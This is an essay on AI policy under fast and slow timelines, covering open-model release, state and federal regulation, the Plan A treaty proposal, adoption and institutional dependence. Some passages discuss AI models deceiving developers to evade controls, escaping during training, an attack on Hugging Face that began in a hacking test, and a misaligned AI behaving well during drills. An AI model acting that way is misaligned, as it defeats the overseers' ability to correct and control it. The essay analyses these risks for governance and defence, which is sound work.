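Even a low risk can be enough to rule out a release. Suppose open access to a model provides 1 unit of benefit a month and a severe engineered pandemic would do 10,000 units of harm. A month of open access then does more expected harm than good if it raises the chance of that pandemic by more than one in 10,000. No existing test can show that a model is safe to that standard, so the decision depends on whether the model has any ability to help engineer a pandemic.

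Someone persuaded by Buterin might still object that leaving such a model with one company is just as dangerous. Giving several independent institutions supervised access would address much of that concern without putting the weights online. Before such a model exists, governments would need to arrange this access and require a short pre-release hold for testing any open model that might lead the field, because a rule passed after a model's release can apply only to later ones.

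## Light rules before harm occurs

A short pre-release hold for open models is an ex-ante rule, meaning it applies before harm occurs. Many people who expect AI to do far more good than harm want as few such rules as possible, and call this light regulation. The term covers three very different policies. A government can make no special rules for AI and rely on existing laws and lawsuits. It can require developers to provide information by publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and admitting auditors. Or it can stop other governments from making rules, as when a US federal law overrides state laws (preemption).

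If transformative AI is decades away, the differences between these policies are modest, because each leaves developers fairly free and legislatures have time to correct mistakes. The differences matter much more if it arrives within a few years. A government with no AI rules loses time and evidence but can still legislate whenever it chooses. Information duties help officials see danger earlier, but usually don't give them the power to stop it. Preemption blocks state legislatures from making rules, and they have passed nearly all the American rules on advanced AI so far.

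### Why early rules misfire

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, illustrate the case for waiting with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of copies. Congress required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked this and to pay royalties on recorders and blank tapes. People then started copying music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled that it did not cover an early portable MP3 player either. The Act is still in force. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks much better in hindsight.

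Their example from AI is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the comparison makes the bill's threshold look a little worse than it was. A regulator could have updated the definition of a covered model fairly quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass a new bill.

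Rules can also do harm by holding back useful technology. Winter and Bullock say excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. A rule that delayed a medical breakthrough could also cause deaths.

The 1992 Act is good evidence that legislators target rules badly and rarely fix them afterwards. It is weaker evidence that early rules hold a technology back, since people could copy music on computers, which the Act didn't cover. How badly a rule can miss its target also depends on what it requires. Specifying the circuits in a recorder meant predicting which machines people would use, while a duty to report serious accidents requires much less foresight. The argument for waiting is therefore strong for detailed technical requirements but fairly weak for duties to report information.

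### Why waiting has to start early

The opposite difficulty is that technology changes faster than law can follow, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Winter and Bullock add that institutions are bad at anticipating exponential growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year, enough to make it about nine times as large in ten years.

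Even after a law has been drafted and passed, it takes time to have any effect. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, to take effect about a year later. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 whose audits begin in 2028, roughly a year and a half after signing. The length of software task that AI can handle has been doubling about every seven months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. At that pace, it will grow more than fivefold between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audit.

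Building expertise takes even longer. Governments compete with salaries many times what they can pay, and they hire slowly. They also need secure ways to test models and handle trade secrets. Winter and Bullock note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as the United States gives its counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

### Radical optionality

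Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, from April 2026, tries to satisfy both arguments by separating the power to regulate well from the decision to regulate. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now and prepare as fast as they can. The case rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to respond.
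3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock's first measure is for developers to publish what they can without harming their business and send more sensitive material to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that Winter and Bullock say would have required only an email every few months from each of about five companies. The government dropped it after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Once reporting works, independent auditors would check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

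They also want a federal law to protect whistleblowers. SB 53 gives its special protection only to employees whose job involves catastrophic risk. A bipartisan Senate bill would protect anyone at an AI company who warns the government of a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Covering legal conduct matters because Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning.

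The rest of the programme builds capacity. Agencies would test models, exchange results with allies, set security standards for AI companies and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Legislators could write if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on these measures. They argue that a measure with only a 5 percent chance of improving a change as large as the industrial revolution would still be worth its cost. The argument is persuasive about money, but experienced staff and the attention of senior officials are scarcer, and a bigger budget increases those only slowly.

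Timing is a harder problem. If a government needs four years to build a capable regulator and starts at the end of 2026, the regulator will be ready at the end of 2030. It would then operate for more than half of a ten-year window, but it would be too late if transformative AI arrives between 2027 and 2029. A reporting duty, a whistleblower law and some emergency hiring could be in place within about a year, so in the fast case radical optionality would be limited to these measures.

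The proposal's weakest point is deciding when to use the powers. In a July summary, Bullock (2026) says he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to regulate. One official might think the 2026 incidents were already enough to justify using them, while another might want to wait for casualties. Both could support the preparations and then spend the critical months arguing. Agreeing on the warning signs beforehand would help, but Winter and Bullock do not choose any.

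A regulator might also understand a danger but lack the legal authority to act on it. The essay leaves out broader emergency powers, such as an expanded Defense Production Act, because a government could use them to entrench itself. The regulator might therefore have to ask for a new law from Congress, which passed only 27 in 2023. American coal mining is a discouraging precedent. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, when accidents were killing more than 2,000 coal miners a year, but gave federal inspectors no right to enter a mine until 1941. If-then rules could prevent a similar delay because the legislature would vote on the power in advance. They are one of many suggestions in the essay, but they would matter more than most of the others if transformative AI arrived within a few years.

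Some readers worry instead that government will do too much. Jack Clark of Anthropic supports every recommendation but warns in *Import AI 456* that a motivated government can turn a mild authority into a far more forceful one than its drafters imagined. Winter and Bullock accept that this has already happened, describing the US Department of War as apparently abusing emergency authorities to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They see no full solution to this, but suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such a rule might stop officials from using AI to break the law, but they could still stretch their legal powers over an AI company.

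### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Kapoor and Narayanan share the preference for restraint but draw the line differently. Their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of expected harm rather than demonstrated harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
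- It bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral action.

These three features are matters of degree, and an intervention with more of them needs a better justification. A transparency law like California's has few of them, since it restricts little and went through a legislature. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, had all three to some extent.

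Kapoor and Narayanan give an earlier example of lawmakers overreaching. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised putting any description of bomb-making online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. AI will not be the last technology with dangerous uses, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect each new one to bring calls for similar powers.

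The second criterion fits misuse, the essay's subject, much better than it fits loss of control. If a terrorist uses a model to attack a hospital, restricting the developer burdens someone other than the attacker. But if a developer's own system escapes during training, the developer is responsible, and a rule about how it trains its systems is closer to ordinary factory safety law. Someone could accept all three criteria and still favour strict limits on automated AI research, provided a legislature passed them and the evidence of danger was good.

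Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little about resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and institutions, which the US government handles badly because it has accumulated so many veto points and procedures, but the executive branch can restrict an AI company on its own. Restriction is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls on whoever created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan expect politicians who neglect resilience to be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

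If this diagnosis is right, resilience policies would probably fare badly in the fast case, because a government that cannot coordinate its agencies over ten years is unlikely to do so in two. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is sensible advice, but they don't say how long the improvement would take.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) draws the opposite conclusion about risk. He calls the original normal-technology essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI and agrees that its economic predictions fit the evidence so far, but he asks what follows if it is wrong. He lists meatpacking and coal mining as normal technologies that went through a dangerous period before regulation caught up, and points out that cars never "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".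 If a technology can improve itself, people might not be able to survive the dangerous period and learn from it.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson thinks that AI's abilities emerge in ways even its developers can't predict, and that this justifies extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous. They object that he never specifies the restrictions. That is a fair objection to a proposal for new law, but it doesn't answer his point about unpredictability. Unexpected abilities would also disrupt a resilience programme that prepares for known threats one at a time.

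### Binding limits now

The AI Futures Project has made a far more specific demand. In July 2026 it published Plan A, which its *AI 2040* announcement calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a sudden intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

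The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. According to the plan, they could find an estimated 98.5 percent of them. All of these chips go into data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies keep developing AI there under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

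The plan avoids a longer delay because treaties tend to break down, and whoever controlled the missing 1.5 percent of chips might eventually build a dangerous system in secret. Better chips and methods would also make hidden projects easier every year.

Plan A puts unusual weight on reversibility. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo explains that computing power would keep accumulating during the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power and go even faster. He therefore wants the parties to destroy data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. Investors seem unlikely to pay for data centres on those terms without a government guarantee.

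The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. Axios' *First look* reports that the authors know they face a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Semafor found that people who want faster AI development had already dismissed the plan as doom-mongering. One reader of the announcement raised the better objection that a president who believed the danger was real might simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

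The deal's timetable is also tight. Alexander says the inspection technology would need one to two years of work, so a start in mid-2026 would have it ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The interview discusses a president making the decision in 2028 or 2029. But the AI Futures Project's own November forecast has AI replacing a company's research staff in 2027. If that is right, a deal made then would come too late to prevent what it is meant to prevent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. One domestic limit he lists would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development.

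In the slow case, much of Plan A would be a serious mistake. A capability ceiling does little harm if nobody can reach it, but inspectors would still supervise nearly all of the world's advanced chips, and Kapoor and Narayanan's fear of permanent government control would look justified. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and even stricter proposal. It would have a coalition led by the same two countries restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people kept using today's safe applications.

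Winter and Bullock think a ban on developing the most advanced AI is a bad idea and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They ask people who disagree to support their measures anyway while campaigning for more.

IFP takes a position between them. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research. IFP proposes setting thresholds for research activities that pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work, to society's defences, or to products for customers. The policy would not slow research before then, so it would do little harm if the danger never appears. IFP's 23 preparatory recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that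 tests AI models. The difficulty is again where to set the threshold, which IFP wants to be decided through careful analysis.

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants more information. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* takes its title from one of Plan A's central demands, that companies publish how they train their models. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI reports early signs of recursive self-improvement and accepts that governments need to see how capabilities are developing. Such agreement is rare and worth acting on, though OpenAI and the AI Futures Project would surely disagree about how much to publish.

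### What is in force, and when

California and the European Union already impose information duties, and more are to follow. The New York dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit date comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The last two columns show how many months of experience each rule would provide before transformative AI arrived.

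| Rule | Starts | Arrival at end of 2027 | Arrival at end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 29 | 53 |
| California SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | January 2026 | 24 | 48 |
| EU AI Act: the Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose duties | August 2026 | 17 | 41 |
| New York RAISE Act: published safety frameworks, incident reports | January 2027 | 12 | 36 |
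| Illinois SB 315: first duties | January 2027 | 12 | 36 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027, under the proposed delay | 1 | 25 |
| Illinois SB 315: annual independent audits | 2028 | 0 | up to 24 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028, under the proposed delay | 0 | 17 |

The EU delays are less serious than they look, because the duties for the most capable models kept their original dates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, most of which were due in August 2026. Those duties cover the use of AI in areas such as employment and credit, and would do little about a system that escaped its developer. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report violations of the Act.

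The Illinois delay matters more because audits are the only provision in the state laws that would let an outsider check a company's claims. No company will have had an audit if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, and each will have had about two if it arrives at the end of 2029.

Reporting deadlines are short enough even for very fast AI progress. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents and New York allows 72 hours. If AI capability were doubling every month, it would grow by about 40 percent in 15 days. The longer delay is between a report and a response, because neither state law lets officials halt a training run. Fines are a weak substitute. New York's law covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

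The definitions may also miss the most useful warnings. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report it.

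The rules cover even less of what companies do with AI internally. California requires large developers to send regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally to a state emergency office that usually handles fires and earthquakes. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, companies don't have to disclose most information about how far they have automated their own research. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, this is the information governments would need most, because a model could speed up research inside a company for months before any customer saw it.

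### Could Congress sweep the state laws away?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute has displaced the state laws, although politicians have tried repeatedly. A mid-2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. Its sponsors shortened the ban to five years and added exemptions, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language by November 2025.

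In December 2025 President Trump tried another route, an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest hit because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state. However, a president cannot repeal a state law by order; Congress has to do it or give an agency the power to. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such attempt since the order, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers its argument that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws.

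The most serious attempt so far is a House draft proposed in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about advanced AI. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

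There are good reasons to want a federal standard, since developers sell the same model in every state and few states can handle secret technical reports. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually have the main responsibility. But they object to displacing state laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. They say Congress has never done this for any other emerging technology, and that the harm from conflicting state rules on advanced AI is almost purely hypothetical so far.

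Preemption can be harder to undo than the other light policies:

| Choice | How to undo it | What is lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | Any state or Congress passes a law | Time, and the records nobody had to keep |
| Information duties | The legislature repeals them | Little, since officials keep what they learned |
| Executive order against state laws | A later president revokes it, or courts reject the challenges | Legal costs, and bills that nervous states abandon |
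| Preemption with federal audits | Congress repeals it, or it expires | State experiments, though federal auditors keep their knowledge |
| Preemption with nothing in its place | Congress repeals it, or it expires | State experiments and most of the information |

An expiry date helps much less in the fast case than in the slow one, where transformative AI is decades away and a three-year freeze is a brief interruption. A three-year freeze that began in July 2027 would end in July 2030, after the 2027 to 2029 period had passed. A state that signed a new law that day might need another 3 to 18 months to put it fully into effect.

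Preemption with nothing in its place is the least reversible of the light-touch choices, because it can remove the evidence for reversing it. After a visible AI disaster, Congress might repeal a freeze as quickly as it passed the Patriot Act, which took about six weeks from the September 2001 attacks. But trouble inside an AI company might stay hidden, especially if the freeze had suspended the reports that would reveal it.

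A bill that preempts state laws could still be better than the present ones in the fast case. Two federal audits a year starting in 2027, if they actually happened, would reveal more before 2030 than one Illinois audit a year starting in 2028. Congress could guard against the risk that they don't happen by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working, and by reviving the state laws automatically if the auditors miss their first deadline.

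## Rapid adoption: experience gained and dependence created

Governments often keep AI rules light so that businesses and public services will start using AI quickly. Adoption policy encourages this more directly by making AI cheaper, easier or legally safer to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such policy to have decades to work. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, an office might come to depend on AI before its staff have learned to supervise it.

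### What adoption policy does

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for training and open data. These are complements of automation, meaning they become more valuable as machines do more of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect private firms to spend too little on them because everyone else benefits too.

Legal clarity can matter as much as money for adoption. US aviation regulators set rules for small drones in 2016, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly. Liability for AI is still unclear in many fields, and a hospital that doesn't know who pays when an AI system misses a tumour may decide not to buy one. Badly drawn rules can also discourage adoption. For example, a law that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that rejects claims.

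Governments can also buy AI for their own services or subsidise firms that buy it. These measures increase use sooner than training does but are riskier. A subsidised subscription ties the customer to one supplier and helps pay for that supplier's next model, whereas a trained worker can use any company's product. If transformative AI is close, the subsidy might make it arrive slightly sooner.

### Ding's marathon

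Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the strategic argument for adoption. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". He thinks a country gains lasting power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, he says the test is whether breakthroughs at Stanford or Tsinghua reach small businesses in Iowa or the Chinese province of Qinghai. He expects AI to take decades to spread this way, as electricity did.

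On that time scale, a training programme that began in 2027 would, in the fast case, produce most of its gains after transformative AI had arrived. The comparison with electricity might also fail, because people had to redesign factories before they could make full use of electric motors, whereas strong AGI could do much of the redesigning itself. A separate RAND report considers both the possibility that rivals might copy the first country to develop AGI and catch up, and the possibility that this country might be able to make its lead permanent. Ding's history cannot settle which would happen, because none of the earlier technologies could help to spread itself.

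Jackson combines the two races, with the marathon starting where the sprint ends. The marathon's winner is whoever accumulates the largest benefits after subtracting the harm from accidents, so a country that adopted AI later but managed it better could overtake the leader. This is a good argument for careful adoption, provided the leader has not locked in its advantage first.

### How far adoption has gone

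Measures of adoption differ widely because they count different things.

| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | Businesses that use AI, each counted equally | 24.6% |
| US Census Bureau, October 2026 | The same, for businesses with at least 250 staff | 40.7% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Businesses in its payment data that paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
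| US worker survey, late 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, late 2025 | Businesses that use AI, weighted by number of staff | 78% |

The Census figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the Ramp figure, and *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) gives the two from late 2025. Brown explains that the Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 staff, while the Atlanta Fed's weighting counts every employee of a bank that uses AI somewhere.

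The Census series is the most useful for judging speed. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent about ten and a half months later. At that pace, half of US businesses would be using AI towards the end of 2029. Adoption this fast could overlap with the arrival of transformative AI, so adoption policy cannot assume that one will end before the other begins.

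Most use is still light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Models have improved considerably since the survey, but it suggests that most firms could still have gone back to their old methods in early 2026, and those methods are easiest to maintain while people still use them.

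### What institutions can learn in time

Early adoption gives institutions experience they would otherwise have to gain in an emergency. Staff learn which records are missing, which tasks the AI does badly and who has the authority to turn it off. Defenders can also practise with tools they will need against cyberattacks. The joint essay in Asterisk gives learning and defence as reasons to welcome the spread of AI through the economy.

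Wide use also reveals rare faults. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one case out of 10,000. A trial of 1,000 cases has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault, while a service that handles 50,000 cases will almost certainly reveal it. But the mistake will affect five people on average. That may be acceptable if the mistake is a badly worded letter, but not if it is a cancelled disability payment.

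Jackson similarly suggests that small AI accidents could be a good sign, because they show that people are experimenting and learning. But he also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents, while only one in five had a mature way of governing them. A company without mature governance may not notice its accidents, let alone tell others about them.

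Faster progress would reduce the value of some of this experience. If suppliers replace their models every few months, what a hospital learns about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next. Its knowledge of its own procedures will last longer. For example, if it learns that it needs three days to restore its appointment system without AI, that remains useful whichever model it adopts next.

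### How dependence builds up

Dependence can grow through a series of decisions that each look sensible. Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers who each settle ten claims a day. It introduces an AI system that can handle most of the claims and lets its staff shrink to 30. (The numbers are invented.)

If the system fails, the remaining staff can settle 300 claims a day, so 700 more people wait each day. After two working weeks the backlog is 7,000. This assumes all 30 staff can still settle claims without the AI. Some may have been hired after it was introduced, and the old manuals may be out of date.

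The supplier then gains bargaining power. Rehiring 70 people at £40,000 each would cost £2.8 million a year. A supplier that first charged £500,000 could ask for several times as much at renewal, and paying it would still cost the office less than rehiring. If a rival offered the same service for £500,000 and switching cost £300,000, the first supplier could not ask for much more than £800,000.

The AI then starts to take over decisions. Thirty people cannot read 1,000 claims a day carefully, so they begin to approve the AI's answers without checking them. Managers notice that approval only adds delay and let the system pay or refuse claims by itself. Later, other agencies connect their computers to its decisions. The office can still switch the system off, but nobody wants to be responsible for doing so because several other services would stop too.

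Australia went through part of this sequence with far simpler technology. From 2016 its government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, that estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging their annual income. As a result, the government demanded money from many people who did not owe it. It had removed much of the human checking, and it used the method for more than three years before agreeing to refund about 470,000 debts.

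Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. Researchers in Poland examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The doctors may have come to rely on the tool and become less attentive without it. But the study was not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain some of the fall.

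Skills also disappear when nobody trains replacements. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would be better than them within five years. The number of radiologists is now projected to grow for decades. Training one takes roughly a decade, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice would still be short of them. If Hinton had been right, a country that ignored him would have wasted some training places, a much smaller loss.

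Health care also shows the risk of relying on a single supplier. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handled a large share of American medical claims. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month, 94 percent reported financial effects and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care. The company handled payments rather than treatment, but the hospitals had few other ways to get paid. AI services can also become unavailable suddenly, even without an attack, as happened when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026.

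### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from single institutions to whole societies. They call the result gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that comes from many small improvements in AI rather than a sudden takeover.

Their argument starts from the fact that companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to use it, and the institution then has less reason to look after the people it no longer needs. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and people's losses can reinforce one another. People who earn less have less political influence, and a government that needs them less may pass laws that weaken them further.

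*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, accepts much of this mechanism but disputes where it leads. People would lose their wages, but some would own the companies and machines, and governments could tax the income. The most convincing versions of the scenario therefore end with a small group of people holding extreme power, or depend on the AI being misaligned. The post gives a rough guess that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. It also argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss, since an aligned system might make much better decisions than people.

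Ownership may give less protection than this suggests. It protects people only while a state enforces it, and someone who loses their savings cannot fall back on a wage if nobody pays wages. People can also keep formal authority after losing real control. Britain collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money. But English kings gave up that power after a civil war and a revolution, so their example is weak support for the idea that such a loss can go unnoticed.

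For most people these outcomes may differ little, because they would lose their influence either way, to machines or to a few owners. The disagreement about time matters more for policy. The critical notes argue that because the process is gradual, people can respond once they understand it better, perhaps with AI's help. That works only if institutions can still withdraw AI by then.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the theory on different grounds, arguing that the theory includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that might slow the process, such as organised resistance. People also react to what they expect. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. In his July keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan similarly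 warned that the political backlash would grow if AI researchers set no boundaries and simply accepted that AI would take over much of their work.

The theory overlooks resistance, but resistance may become harder as automation spreads. A strike is powerful because the employer needs the strikers. When the benefits office had 100 staff, they could have stopped the service, but once the AI was settling claims by itself, the remaining staff could barely slow it down.

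Direct evidence of disempowerment is limited to individuals so far. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the type of user may have changed. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly than average.

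The rates are low, and conversations about relationships are weak evidence of whether governments still need their citizens. The ratings are more worrying for adoption policy, because if people like the systems that take decisions away from them, customer satisfaction will be a poor warning of dependence.

### Testing whether adoption can be reversed

An organisation can reverse its adoption of AI if it can restore the service by other means before the interruption does unacceptable damage. A town can wait several weeks for tax letters, but a hospital that loses grid power may have only a few days of backup generation. The same AI product can therefore be easy to withdraw from one service and almost impossible to withdraw from another. Withdrawal can also become harder even if the software stays the same, for example when the last employee who knows the old procedure retires.

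Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill is not always disempowering, and give the example of sailors who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. For an individual sailor that is probably right. But the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. A skill that most people have lost is much easier to recover if somebody has kept it, and the US Merchant Marine Academy could help because it had never stopped teaching celestial navigation.

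Four tests would show an outsider whether an organisation can still turn back:

1. It has a working manual fallback. Managers switch the AI off for a day without warning most of the staff and measure how much of the service continues. A plan that nobody has practised does not count.
2. It has a second supplier. Another system handles a small share of the real work all year, and takes over all of it for at least one day. If both suppliers use the same underlying model or data centres, the organisation fails the test.
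3. The AI has limited permissions. The organisation lists everything the system can do without approval. Someone who doesn't work for the supplier then withdraws one of those permissions and checks that the system has lost it.
4. The organisation keeps records of decisions. An auditor picks 100 past decisions at random and tries to reconstruct the reasons from the evidence on file. The AI's own explanation is not enough.

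These precautions cost money. The benefits office saves £2.3 million a year by replacing 70 jobs with an AI that costs £500,000. To be able to do half the work by hand, it would have to keep 50 caseworkers instead of 30, which would reduce the saving to £1.5 million. In the slow case, the extra staff might look like a waste for many years. In the fast case, keeping them could be the only way to change supplier or reject a dangerous system, and the office would still be spending much less than before.

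A misaligned AI might behave well during a drill, as it might in any other test. The drill is still worthwhile, because it mainly tests whether people can do without the AI.

### Tax letters and power grids

In the first case, an AI system in a tax office drafts replies to taxpayers, and an officer edits and sends them. In the second, an AI system runs a power grid by itself, deciding which power stations produce electricity and opening and closing switches.

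| Test | Drafting in a tax office | Autonomous operation of a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | Officers write the letters, with some delay | Operators can take over only if they practise and the grid has spare capacity |
| Second supplier | Easy, perhaps an open model on the office's own computers | Hard, because a second system must follow the grid constantly and take over in moments |
| Limited permissions | The AI can read one file and write a draft, but cannot send it or change an account | The AI needs broad permissions to do the job at all |
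| Records of decisions | The office keeps every draft beside the letter it sent | The system can log every action, but people can review them only afterwards |

The tax office passes fairly easily. Its main danger is that officers stop reading the drafts, which would let the AI's mistakes reach the public unchecked. This happened with New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law and had no officer reviewing its answers. Managers can test whether officers are still reading carefully by putting deliberate mistakes into some drafts and counting how many the officers catch. With these checks, a tax office could adopt drafting tools quickly in both the fast and the slow case.

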